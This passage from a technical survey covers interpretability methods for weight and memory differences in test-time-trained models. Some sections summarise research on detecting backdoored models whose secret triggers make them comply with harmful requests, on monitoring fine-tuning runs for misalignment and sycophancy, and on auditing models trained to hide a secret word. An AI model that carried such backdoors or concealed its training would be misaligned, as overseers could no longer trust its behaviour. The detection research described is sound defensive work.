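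Young attributes the 4B model's failure to the training objective. That dictionary had a lower reconstruction error than the one for the 0.8B model, so more training on the same loss would probably not help, and Young proposes a loss that rewards alignment with writes. According to an appendix, however, the test succeeds over 89% of the time across the whole range of Qwen sizes, which contradicts the 4B result. On DeltaNet, the test fails because the layer never forgets. Its memory sums up the whole text, almost 98% of its variance lies in one direction, and the atoms learn that average direction instead of the latest write. This failure matters here because TTT-Linear and LaCT have no forgetting rate either.

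### What the atoms respond to

Of the 2,048 atoms in the main dictionary, 316 were ever active on held-out text. Young describes three in detail. F1335 is active at punctuation next to the numerals of a list, on about 5% of tokens. F53 responds to pieces of proper names that the text has just introduced, and F63 responds to words that continue a factual statement. These descriptions identify where a write happens but not which fact it stores, although F53 would be a natural place to look for "Korvustre".

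Young also traced which attention heads respond to each atom. These traces need checking because one of the three heads is in layer 5, which runs before layer 9 and so cannot read layer 9's memory.

Another atom, F412, has only a small causal effect. Removing it at 150 positions lowered the log-probability of the word it promotes most by a median of 0.116, a fall in probability of about 11%. But the model ranked that word around 68,000th before the removal and 77,000th after it, so the change would almost never affect the generated text.

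The dictionary also changes from one training run to the next. With different random seeds, the numbers of registers and bundles varied by about 4 to 12%, but fewer than 1% of individual atoms reappeared with a cosine similarity above 0.9. A researcher who finds a "proper-name atom" in one dictionary therefore cannot expect to find it in another. Alignment with writes falls as models grow, from 0.262 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.152 at 4 billion and 0.085 at 27 billion. The three measurements come from different layers, so size may not be the only cause.

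### Predicting the effect on a word

WriteSAE includes a formula for how an atom changes the score of a word. If an experimenter adds o_i r_iᵀ to the memory at position t, the logit of word w at a later position n changes by approximately

Δℓ_n[w] ≈ G (r_i·q_n)(o_i·E_w)

where G is the product of the forgetting factors α from t+1 to n. The two dot products play the same roles as those in the formula for In-Place TTT. (Young's equations put the key on different sides of the matrix in different places, and the version here keeps it on the right. A full version would also pass o_i through the head's output matrix.)

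To derive this, compare two runs of the memory, one with the added atom and one without. Both receive the same additive writes afterwards, so these cancel when one memory is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference D changes only by

D_s = α_s D_(s−1) (I − β_s k_s k_sᵀ)

If r_i is nearly orthogonal to every later key, the bracket barely changes D, and only the forgetting factors have much effect on it. A later sentence that produces the same key removes part or all of the atom.

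Young reports a median R² of 0.98, where 1 means that the formula explains all the variation in the measured changes. Young says in the main text that the formula has no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, G was fitted by least squares, with a separate value for each combination of prompt, atom and word, to account for what later layers do to the signal. So much fitting makes a high R² easy to reach. In a separate test of 2,000 edits, the formula predicted the right direction of change 84.6% of the time, but the predicted and measured sizes correlated at only 0.16. R² was −0.06, slightly worse than guessing the average change every time. R² was also negative on Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B.

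Young also used the formula to steer text, writing its direction for a word into three consecutive memory positions at three times the normal strength. Words that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in every continuation, up from a third, while words ranked much lower never appeared. These edits show that the memory can influence output, but they use directions calculated from the word vectors, so they do not test the learned atoms.

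### Small directions that matter

A dictionary trained on squared error gains most from reproducing the largest directions in the memory. In *SPARE*, Wan, Zheng and Chen (2026) studied a Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters and 192 heads, each with a 256-by-256 memory. They counted how many singular directions each head needs to keep 95% of the sum of its squared singular values. The count was usually far below 256 and varied widely between heads.

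The memory seems to have little in it, but compressing it reduced recall. Keeping an average of 64 key directions per head, chosen from the keys in sample texts, lowered accuracy on a four-choice recall test from 70.5% to 60.4%. Keeping 32 lowered it to 56.8%. Guessing gives 25%. Some of what the model needs for recall therefore lies in directions that contribute little to the size of the matrix. A registry code that appears once in a long document is likely to be stored in those directions, so a dictionary that explains 95% of ΔW may still miss it. Recall from the reconstructed memory is a better score for a dictionary than the share of variance it explains.

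Their method also suggests a way to compare texts. A memory that starts at zero can only contain directions spanned by past keys, so Wan and colleagues could fix one set of key directions per head in advance and use it for every text. The same limit applies to the ΔW of any single-matrix memory whose starting weights do not fade. Describing each ΔW by what it returns for a fixed set of key directions would put all contexts in the same coordinates, but would lose whatever falls outside those directions.

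### Atoms from training gradients

A test-time-trained memory changes its weights by gradient steps, so a dictionary of gradients is a closer model for it than a dictionary of recurrent states. Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, learned one from an ordinary fine-tuned model, Gemma-3 4B. The fine-tuning had adjusted 2.2 million numbers in small add-on matrices, using 5,000 pairs of instructions and answers. Rosser computed the gradient for each pair separately and then:

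1. reduced each gradient to 6,800 numbers and rescaled them, so that a step of a given size in any direction would change the loss by about the same amount;
2. scaled every gradient to length 1, so that only its direction mattered;
3. learned 500 atoms, with a penalty that kept most coefficients at zero.

Rosser scored each atom's coherence by taking the 20 documents in which it was strongest and averaging the cosine similarity between every pair of their unreduced gradients. The score is close to 1 when the documents would all change the model in the same way. Of the 500 atoms, 43 scored above 0.1, and five of those scored above 0.5. Rosser describes most of the remaining 457 as noise or overly broad mixtures.

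The five best atoms corresponded to short factual questions, grammar correction, yes/no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting items into categories. Rosser then added five atoms to the model's weights and subtracted them, at several strengths, and counted how often the matching behaviour appeared in answers to 100 questions.

| Atom | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
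| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The bulleted-list result is strong evidence that a direction found without labels can control a specific behaviour. The falls to zero are weaker evidence, because damaging the model can also stop a behaviour, and Rosser notes that the yes/no atom made the answers incoherent at high strength. A comparison with random directions of the same size would have shown how much of each fall came from damage, but the published comparison includes only the unchanged model. An atom's coherence was a poor guide to how well it controlled behaviour, since the atom with the largest effect was among the least coherent.

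Rosser's atoms grouped documents by kind of task rather than topic. This is a drawback for reading a memory, because a dictionary learns what many examples have in common, but much of what a reader wants from ΔW occurs in only one document. An atom might well represent "a code follows a place name", but the code GC-483 itself would have to come from a combination of atoms or end up in the dictionary's reconstruction error.

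### Splitting weights by what the model uses

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components and tests which of them the network needs for each input. Two early versions, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, worked mainly on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a small language model.

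The method writes every weight matrix as a sum of outer products, called components, plus a small remainder. The sum may have more components than the matrix has rows, so they need not be at right angles as singular directions are. A second network takes the model's activations on a text and assigns each component an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. During training, the method multiplies each component by a number between its g and 1 and penalises any resulting change in the model's predictions. It picks some of these multipliers at random and searches for others that change the predictions as much as possible. Further penalties keep most importances at zero.

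A component with an importance of zero must therefore be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination with other unimportant components. Without this rule, the method could learn a separate component for each training text that reproduces the right output for that text alone. Such a lookup table works when only the right component is on, but fails when the others are partly on too. The same rule could help with ΔW, where many sets of factors give the same matrix, because it would narrow the choice based on how the model uses the memory.

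The model had 67 million parameters and four layers. Of 38,912 available components, about 10,000 were in use, with an average of 205 needed at each token. Many were easy to describe, such as one in the second attention layer that responds to forms of "to be". Keeping only the components with nonzero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, the level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition was robust only to a limited search for damaging combinations of components. The predictions had diverged by 0.83 after 20 search steps and by 40.2 after 320. Individual components varied between training runs, as WriteSAE's atoms did. On average, a component's best match in a second run had a cosine similarity of 0.28.

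Larger models appear to need a different training signal. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried the method on one matrix each from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. A language model was given four texts in which a component was active and one that belonged to another component, and had to pick the odd one out. It was right 20% and 22% of the time, where guessing gives 20%. The scores rose to 62% and 57% with Cao and colleagues' own method, which uses one sparse code both to reconstruct the model's activations and to switch the weight components on and off, and trains the active components to reproduce the matrix's output directly. But their method drops the requirement that the components add up to the original weights. That may be acceptable for explaining what a matrix usually does, but applied to ΔW it could leave stored content unaccounted for.

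Both groups suggest applying their methods to weight changes, but neither has done so. Bushnaq and colleagues propose describing each gradient step by the existing components it strengthens, weakens or alters. For a memory network, that would mean decomposing W_0 once and then describing every write in terms of W_0's components. Fitting a new decomposition to each ΔW would take far too much compute, since Cao and colleagues trained on two billion tokens for a single matrix.

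### What a deeper memory would change

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a learned dictionary of writes for TTT-MLP, LaCT or Titans, so the rest of this section is inference from how those memories work.

A write to TTT-MLP changes two matrices, and a write to LaCT changes three. An atom would need one part for each matrix and a single coefficient for all of them. With LaCT's 384-by-384 matrices, an atom made of three outer products takes 2,304 numbers, compared with 442,368 for an unrestricted one, so size is not an obstacle. The replacement test is harder to interpret because the effects of the parts are not additive. Changing the hidden layers alters the features that the last layer receives, so the experimenter would have to replace the parts both separately and together. Every text starts from the same W_0, which helps because a given hidden neuron then starts with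 the same role in every context.

Updating in chunks breaks the match between atoms and writes. TTT-MLP updates every 16 tokens, so the change to each matrix can combine up to 16 outer products. A LaCT chunk of 2,048 tokens can fill all 384 directions of a matrix, and Muon then makes them about equally strong. No sum of 32 outer products could then capture more than about 8% of the update's squared size. Capturing 95% of that size would take about 365 directions, so the update would also lose the low-rank structure that Wan and colleagues found. It would be better to train the dictionary on each token's gradient, recorded during a rerun of the memory. The experimenter could then add up the tokens' atoms to get the chunk's update and, if the memory uses Muon, orthogonalise the sum.

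The test must also change for a Titans memory because it uses momentum. Most of a new write's effect is still in the momentum buffer, so the experimenter must replace the gradient there as well as in the weights.

In a multi-layer memory, an inserted atom changes the gradients of every later token, so the later writes no longer cancel as they do in Young's derivation, and no simple product of forgetting factors describes the outcome. The same sentence may also activate different atoms depending on what came before it. A researcher could measure this in a chunked memory, because the layer computes all the gradients in the first chunk at W_0, whatever the text. They could learn a dictionary from the first chunks of many documents, then place the sentence about Korvustre Wharf after several openings and check whether the same atoms still describe its write.

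## Weight differences and task vectors

Researchers who compare a fine-tuned model with its original often work directly on the weight difference, without a learned dictionary. They add it to other models, look for its largest directions, or move parts of it from one model to another. Most of this is matrix arithmetic and takes little enough compute to repeat on thousands of memory differences. Almost all published results come from fine-tuned models and single-matrix recurrent layers, though one study averages the weights of Titans memories.

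### Adding and subtracting weights

Ilharco and colleagues introduced the task vector in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). It is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

An experimenter can then build a model with weights θ_pre + λτ for any scale λ. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) recount in *Watch the Weights* that the original work showed such arithmetic can add or remove functions in vision models.

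A memory difference fits this definition, with W_0 in place of θ_pre. Setting λ to 0 restores the initial weights, and setting it to 1 gives the weights after the memory has processed the context. Larger values have a limited effect in TTT-Linear because the layer normalises the memory's output, which removes its overall scale. Doubling ΔW therefore doesn't double the memory's contribution. As λ grows, the layer's output approaches the normalised output of ΔW alone.

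A task vector also contains everything else that fine-tuning changed, such as the format and length of the answers. Later researchers reduced this problem by fine-tuning two copies of a model on opposite examples and subtracting one from the other:

w = θ₊ − θ₋

Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's cancels whatever both copies learned, at least approximately. To get the training examples, the researchers told a model to show a trait or its opposite, collected its answers, and removed the instruction before training. Adding the weight difference w to a model's weights changed how sycophantic it was, meaning how readily it agreed with a user who was wrong. The change often carried over to unfamiliar questions better than the change from adding a vector to the activations, and it affected the content of answers as well as their tone.

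The same researchers used w to monitor training by comparing an "evil" vector with the weight changes from new fine-tuning runs. Using cosine similarity, they identified most of the runs that had made a model broadly misaligned, without needing to find a prompt that made it misbehave. The tests covered fairly simple tasks, and the check for side effects used only narrow multiple-choice questions.

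The same subtraction is much easier with a test-time-trained memory, since it takes two readings instead of two fine-tuning runs. Suppose document A gives the code of Korvustre Wharf as GC-483, and document B is identical except that it says GC-917. Then

δ = W_after(A) − W_after(B)

contains no separate copy of W_0, and most of the shared text cancels. What remains is the effect of the changed code, including its effect on later writes. Adding δ to the memory of document B proves nothing, because the sum is the memory of document A by definition. A real test would add δ to the memory of a differently worded document that also gives the code as GC-917, and check whether the model now answers GC-483.

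### Singular vectors as detectors

Zhong and Raghunathan wanted to find out what a model had learned from fine-tuning without seeing the training data. Their method computes the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning for the attention and MLP output matrices in each layer. From each difference, it keeps the 20 output directions with the largest singular values. It then runs ordinary conversations through the model and records the range of cosine similarities between the activations and each direction. It flags any later input whose similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range.

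They tested this on models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests when a secret trigger phrase is present, and on models after unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge.

| Fine-tuned models | Relevant inputs flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors from low-rank fine-tuning, four trigger types | 100% each | 0.2–0.4% |
| Same method, a fifth type with several triggers | 66.7% | 0.2% |
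| Backdoors from full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 93.3–100% | about 0.6% |
| Backdoors from poisoned human feedback, five models | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning of harmful content (Circuit Breaker) | 95.4% | 0.9% |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity (Zephyr-RMU) | 36.2% | 0.7% |

On the five models with poisoned feedback, a competing detector that uses only a model's answers caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a 2% false-alarm rate. The researchers' own method needed to subtract the original weights to work reliably. When they decomposed the fine-tuned weights alone, they caught every trigger in two of these models but only 7% in another, with false alarms near 10%.

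The results summary gives a range of 93% to 100% for backdoors, which leaves out the 66.7% case. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 66.7% to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. With rarer trigger words, the share of prompts flagged before the model answered rose from 27.3% to 52.5%. But the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 66.7% to 69.7%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

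A direction can affect a model's behavior even when it works poorly as a detector. In Zephyr-RMU, removing the flagged directions from the activations restored 76.9% of the original model's score on a test of the biology that Zephyr-RMU had been trained to unlearn.

The connection to a memory network is close. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that any number of gradient steps on a single input add up to one outer product. A trigger that appears in many training examples has a similar effect, because the updates from those examples share part of their input. For the fully fine-tuned models, half of the 1,252 training examples contained the trigger.

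A registry code may appear only once in a document, so the largest directions of ΔW are more likely to reflect punctuation, common words or the general topic. These directions also mix stored items. The method would work better for a phrase that recurs hundreds of times.

A topic can be common in the training data and still have no matching direction. Politics made up 3.7% and 1.7% of two samples of training data for the language model OLMo, but when a language model labelled the directions, none matched politics. The lack of a direction for a topic is therefore weak evidence that a memory has stored nothing about it.

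To use the method on a memory, a researcher would compare later queries with the right singular vectors of ΔW, which are its input directions, and list the words whose queries best match each one. The list can only include words from the test text, so a direction that responds to Korvustre Wharf would look meaningless if the text never mentioned the wharf. Examining more than the first direction would also make sense, because in one backdoored model the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest was the twelfth largest in its matrix.

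False alarms are a bigger problem for a memory than for a fine-tuned model. If n − 1 ordinary inputs set the range for a direction, a new ordinary input has a 2/n chance of being the highest or lowest so far. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. Guaranteeing a rate below 1% for 1,000 directions would take 200,000 inputs. A fine-tuned model needs this calibration once, but a memory needs it again for every document, because each document produces new directions. Saving the queries from one large set of texts and comparing them with each new ΔW would avoid most of the repeated work.

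### Moving a fact from one model to another

Singular vectors describe a whole weight difference at once. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, asked which parts of it a model uses to recall a newly learned fact, and at which words. Their method switches each part on or off separately for every token:

θ_c(t) = θ_c,pre + γ_c(t) (θ_c,ft − θ_c,pre)

where c is a component such as one layer's MLP, t is the token position, and γ is either 0 or 1. A more common technique, activation patching, replaces the activations at some point in the network, which also erases whatever earlier layers had put there. Grafting leaves the activations in place and changes only the next computation.

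They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-2 XL and Gemma on 1,000 made-up film facts, each phrased in about ten ways. Each test sentence named one actor and stopped just before the co-star's name. An answer counted as correct if the right name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except those positions gave almost no correct answers. Using them at just one of the two positions was sometimes enough, depending on the model and the sentence. Nief and colleagues conclude that a model can attach a fact to a name as it reads the name, look the fact up just before answering, or do both.

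They then looked more closely at the last token. Models that learn "A starred with B" usually don't learn "B starred with A". The researchers used this to train a model that knew how to answer this kind of question but didn't know the answers. In Gemma and Llama, moving the attention output matrices and MLPs of the later layers into this model recovered most of the missing facts. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

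The main results use template sentences. When Gemma was fine-tuned on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, each with five rewordings, the two positions together still nearly matched the fine-tuned model, but each was weaker alone. Mixing weights also sometimes made a model favour common words such as "the", so a graft may fail because the mixture disrupted the model's output, even if the fact was present.

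For a memory network, the components would be the memory heads of each layer. A researcher could switch ΔW on only at "Korvustre Wharf" in the question, or only at the final "is", to learn when the model retrieves the code. This requires keeping the document's ΔW apart from the writes made during the question:

W(t) = W_0 + γ(t) ΔW_document + ΔW_question(t)

Those later writes must continue. A TTT-Linear model has no attention, so if its memory were frozen after the document, it might fail simply because it could not store which wharf the question was about. TTT-Linear also computes gradients for 16 tokens at a time, so the experimenter would have to choose whether the gradients for the question start from weights that include ΔW_document. Trying both would show whether the choice matters.

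### Whether two contexts can be added

If ΔW worked like a simple list of facts, adding the differences from documents A and B would give the memory of both. With purely additive writes to a single matrix, it does:

ΔW(A then B) = ΔW(A) + ΔW(B)

For a fixed query q, the outputs add in the same way. This assumes that each token has the same key and value whether the model reads the documents separately or together.

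The delta rule breaks the equation because writes from B remove part of what A stored. One write can be rearranged as

W_new = W_old (I − η k kᵀ) + η v kᵀ

so reading B multiplies whatever was already in memory by a matrix P_B, the product of the brackets for all of B's tokens. Comparing the memory that read A and then B with the one that read only B gives

ΔW(A then B) = ΔW(A) P_B + ΔW(B)

In the two-pair memory, let A be the first pair and B the second. Plain addition gives the additive matrix, [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]. P_B is [[0.64, −0.48], [−0.48, 0.36]], and including it gives [[0.64, −0.48], [0.6, 0.8]], exactly the delta-rule result. Saving one extra matrix per document therefore corrects addition for a single-matrix memory. If the memory also forgets, P_B includes the forgetting factors.

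*PICASO* (Liu, Achille and colleagues, 2025) derives this kind of rule for state space models, recurrent layers whose memory changes linearly at each token. In the common Mamba models, each entry of the memory fades at its own rate, so the extra matrix is diagonal and takes little space to store.

No such matrix exists for TTT-Linear, because the normalisation makes each write depend nonlinearly on the current weights. TTT-MLP adds another difficulty. Suppose a hidden neuron outputs ReLU(wx), w starts at −1.5, and each document raises w by 1. For x = 2, the output is 0 at the start and after either document alone, but adding both changes gives w = 0.5 and an output of 1.

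Several groups have mixed the states of trained recurrent models, usually to avoid rereading long documents. *State Soup* (Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2024) averaged states of Mamba-2.8B, each built from a few examples of a task, such as translating words into French. When each state came from four examples, averaging worked about as well as reading all the examples in one sequence. In a single demonstration, a weighted average of the states from a counting task and a translation task made the model continue the count in French, with "quinze".

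Separate parts of an ordinary text were harder to combine. Pióro and colleagues split 10,000 news passages into three pieces of 100 tokens and measured how well the model predicted the third. Combining the states of the first two pieces with the correct fading worked better than a plain average, but reading the two pieces in order was still better. The combination rule is exact for one layer, but in a stack of layers, what a later layer stores about the second piece depends on what earlier layers retain from the first. *PICASO* reports that combined states gave 91% of the improvement from reading the full texts together.

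The same study of Mamba found that states from the same task form clusters even when the model can't perform the task. So it can be possible to tell which task a state came from even if the state isn't useful to the model, which is another reason to treat a successful decoding test with caution.

Jafari, Bergen and colleagues (2025) tested factual questions that require information from two documents in *Studying the Soupability of Documents in State Space Models*. An unmodified Mamba2-8B answered 15.4% exactly right after reading both documents in order, but only 8.7% from the average of their states. They then trained the part of the model that reads the averaged state, but not the part that produces the states, and the score rose to 51.8%. Some of this gain probably comes from learning how to answer such questions, but a poor score from a combined memory still doesn't prove that combining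 destroyed the information.

Scores fell further when weight differences were added than when they were averaged as the number of documents grew. In models fine-tuned on five documents at a time, adding scored 55.1% and averaging 55.8% with two documents, but with ten they scored 25.0% and 38.7%. Averaging can also fail almost completely when there are too many segments. On a test of finding one value among many, a model trained to combine two segments scored 87.0% with two, 45.7% with eight and 2.3% with sixteen, though the total length of the text stayed the same.

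*Weighted State Souping for Efficient Long-Context Retrieval* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) reduced the crowding by giving each stored state a weight that depends on the question. In a Mamba-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy then stayed nearly constant as the number of documents rose to several times that used in training. The paper also proved a limit that no choice of weights can avoid. Suppose one piece of text ends with "The registry code of Korvustre Wharf is" and the next begins with "GC-483", and a second wharf and its code are split in the same way. If the model encodes all four pieces separately and ignores their order, the combined state is identical whichever code belongs to which wharf. An experimenter who divides a text therefore has to keep each fact within one piece.

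The closest test to a deep memory network comes from Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Caching*. They split a text into segments, kept the memory from each, and combined the copies in two ways. One took a weighted average of the memories' weights and queried the resulting network. The other queried each memory and took a weighted average of the outputs. For a single-matrix memory the two are identical, so any gap between them comes from the nonlinearity. If all the memories start from W_0 and the mixing weights γ_i sum to 1, averaging the weights gives

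W_mixed = W_0 + γ_1 ΔW_1 + γ_2 ΔW_2 + …

which is addition of scaled memory differences. The table shows how often models found a hidden item in texts of 16,000 tokens. Deep linear attention is a multi-layer memory with the same dot-product loss as LaCT.

| Memory and hidden item | Ordinary memory | Average of weights | Average of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titans, a number | 75.4% | 83.0% | 88.2% |
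| Titans, a long identifier | 21.2% | 28.6% | 32.2% |
| Deep linear attention, a number | 28.2% | 40.4% | 54.8% |
| Deep linear attention, a long identifier | 4.0% | 14.8% | 18.2% |

Averaging the weights helped in every row, so nonlinear memories can remain useful after some mixing. Averaging the outputs always worked better, by up to 14 points. However, Behrouz and colleagues trained these models with the mixing in place, so the slow weights may have learned to produce memories that mix well. The results don't show that adding two memory differences from a standard Titans model would work.

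### A proposed test on a released model

No published study appears to have scaled, removed and transplanted the ΔW of a TTT-Linear or TTT-MLP model while measuring recall. The procedure proposed below would do this with a released checkpoint.

1. Write documents of fewer than 2,000 tokens, each with 20 invented facts such as registry codes. A TTT model's recall fell sharply in longer texts, and an experiment on ΔW needs a model that can answer the questions in the first place.
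2. Save W_0 for every layer and head, let the model read a document, and save the fast weights W_t at the end of a group of 16 tokens. Include both matrices of TTT-MLP and any bias vectors that the inner loop updates. Neither design forgets, so plain subtraction gives ΔW. A Titans memory would need the decay correction.
3. Compute the singular values of ΔW for each layer and head, and compare them with those from other documents.
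4. Start each question from W_0 + λΔW, with λ at several values from 0 to 2, and let the memory continue to write. Score the log-probability of the correct code minus the average for the other 19 codes in the document. A general tendency to produce codes then doesn't count as recall.
5. Remove one head's ΔW at a time, then one singular direction at a time. For TTT-MLP, remove the changes to its two matrices separately and together.
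6. Transplant ΔW by adding it to the fast weights of a model that has read an unrelated document, and ask about the facts in both.

Some models also keep information outside the fast weights. Mamba-style layers, for example, store the last few tokens for a short convolution, and *PICASO* had to save these separately. An experimenter should fill such buffers with the same neutral text in every condition, so that the answer can't come from them.

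A change in recall means little without controls, since almost any damage to a memory can make a model fail.

| Replacement for ΔW | What it keeps | Expected result if ΔW stores the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random matrices of equal norm | the size of the change in each head | no preference for the correct code |
| ΔW from another document | whatever memory differences have in common | better general prediction than W_0, no recall of these facts |
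| ΔW from the same text with its words shuffled | the vocabulary | codes become likelier, but not the right one for each wharf |

A random matrix usually spreads its size over many more directions than a real ΔW. A stricter random control would keep the singular values of ΔW and randomise only the directions. The ΔW from another document would also provide the control missing from Hu's freezing experiment.

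Shuffling words destroys grammar as well as facts, so a fourth control should swap the codes between wharves and leave the sentences otherwise unchanged. The model should then give the swapped codes. If the original codes still score higher, the score reflects something other than stored facts. Shuffling whole sentences should leave recall mostly intact, and any loss would measure how much ΔW depends on the order of the text.

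The same setup can test addition. The model reads document A, document B, and then both in sequence, each time from W_0. For every head, the experimenter computes

‖ΔW(A then B) − ΔW(A) − ΔW(B)‖ / ‖ΔW(A then B)‖

and then asks all 40 questions with the summed differences in place. An error in the formula could come from the write rule or from changed inputs, since reading A alters the keys and values that deeper layers compute for B. To separate the causes, the experimenter can record B's keys, values and step sizes during the joint reading and write them into a fresh memory that starts at W_0. If the error disappears, the changed inputs were responsible. Any error that remains comes from the write rule itself, through the normalisation in TTT-Linear and also the hidden layer in TTT-MLP.

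## Activation differences and crosscoders

Scaling or transplanting ΔW can show that a model depends on it, but not what it changes for a particular input. Other methods leave both sets of weights unchanged, give the two networks the same inputs, and compare their activations, the intermediate vectors each network computes. Nearly all published work of this kind compares two language models, so the methods need some adapting for memory networks, which take query vectors instead of text.

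### What unrelated text reveals

The simplest comparison is a subtraction. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through models before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they took the middle-layer activation h from both models and averaged the difference over all the samples:

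δ_j = average of (h_after,j − h_before,j)

These averages pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. The researchers converted the averages into tokens with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt about repeating tokens and records the token the model predicts. They also added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. When asked for a joke, one model trained on false facts about baking gave a method for making a cake.

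The researchers call this the Activation Difference Lens. They tried it on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers. An agent built on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had been trained to do, and another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5.

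| What the agent had | Broad subject found (grade 2 or more) | Details found (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and five questions to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Fifty questions to both models | 39% | 1% |

The researchers think these scores may partly reflect a problem with the test models. All the training samples for a model shared a subject, so the model could reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this explanation, they replaced the activation's component along δ with its value from the original model. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried, and predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them.

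Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Even one ordinary sample for every ten fine-tuning samples reduced it considerably, although one small Llama model also learned the false facts less well at that ratio. Broad chat training left little or no trace. A method that works on these 33 models may therefore fail on a model with more varied training, and it could also fail on a memory trained on varied text.

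### One dictionary for two models

An average over many texts can only find differences that are present nearly everywhere. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed a way to sort differences that appear only on some inputs. Their crosscoder takes the activations a_1 and a_2 of two models on the same text and encodes them into one shared list of latent activities:

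z = ReLU(A_1 a_1 + A_2 a_2 + b)

Two decoders then reconstruct each model's activation from that list:

â_1 = D_1 z + c_1

â_2 = D_2 z + c_2

Each latent i has a single activity z_i but two directions, d_i1 in the first model and d_i2 in the second. Training minimises

‖a_1 − â_1‖² + ‖a_2 − â_2‖² + λ Σ_i z_i (‖d_i1‖ + ‖d_i2‖)

The last term is an L1 penalty, which keeps most latents inactive. If a latent helps to reconstruct only one model, the penalty should shrink its direction in the other model to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths:

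r_i = ½ [1 + (‖d_i2‖ − ‖d_i1‖) / max(‖d_i1‖, ‖d_i2‖)]

A value near 0 means the latent belongs to the first model, a value near 1 means it belongs to the second, and a value near ½ means the models share it.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents formed three clear groups, one shared by both models and one specific to each. Each model-specific group had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents, most with no obvious meaning. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) later found that such latents tend to be active on many inputs and to respond to several unrelated things.

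### Latents that only look specific

The L1 penalty can also make a shared latent look specific to one model. Suppose a latent with activity 1 should contribute a vector of length 0.4 to the base model and one of length 1 to the chat model, which gives r = 0.8. For each model, training minimises (s − x)² + λx, where s is the correct length and x is the learned length. The minimum is at x = s − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, the chat vector shrinks to length 0.5 and the base vector shrinks to zero, so r becomes 1 and the latent appears unique to the chat model.

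*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls this complete shrinkage. It also describes latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two latents, one for each model. The L1 penalty is the same for the pair as for a single shared latent, so training does not favor merging them.

To detect both problems, they calculated how much of each supposedly chat-only latent's chat direction best fits the base model's activations, and divided this by the amount that best fits the chat model's activations. The ratio is near 0 for a latent that is specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 latents that looked chat-only failed this test.

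Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a fixed budget by keeping only the largest latent activities across a batch, about 100 per token in their experiments. With no penalty on length, small contributions can survive, and splitting a concept into two latents uses two places in the budget. They tested the latents by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the rest of the chat model. The half of the latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap between the models' predictions near the start of an answer, compared with 6% for the other half.

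Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the difference than the part it reconstructed. With a memory network, anything mentioned only once could easily end up in the part that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

### Finding small changes

A rare, small change adds little to the reconstruction error, so a crosscoder has little reason to spend a latent on it. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem and colleagues add a loss on the difference itself:

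‖(a_2 − a_1) − (D_2 − D_1) z_specific‖²

Here z_specific is the list of latent activities with the shared latents set to zero. The method designates 20% of latents as shared and leaves the rest to explain differences, with a lower limit on how many of the rest can be active. To make the differences larger, the researchers also had each model answer 100,000 prompts and ran all the answers through both models. Training used about 200 million tokens in total.

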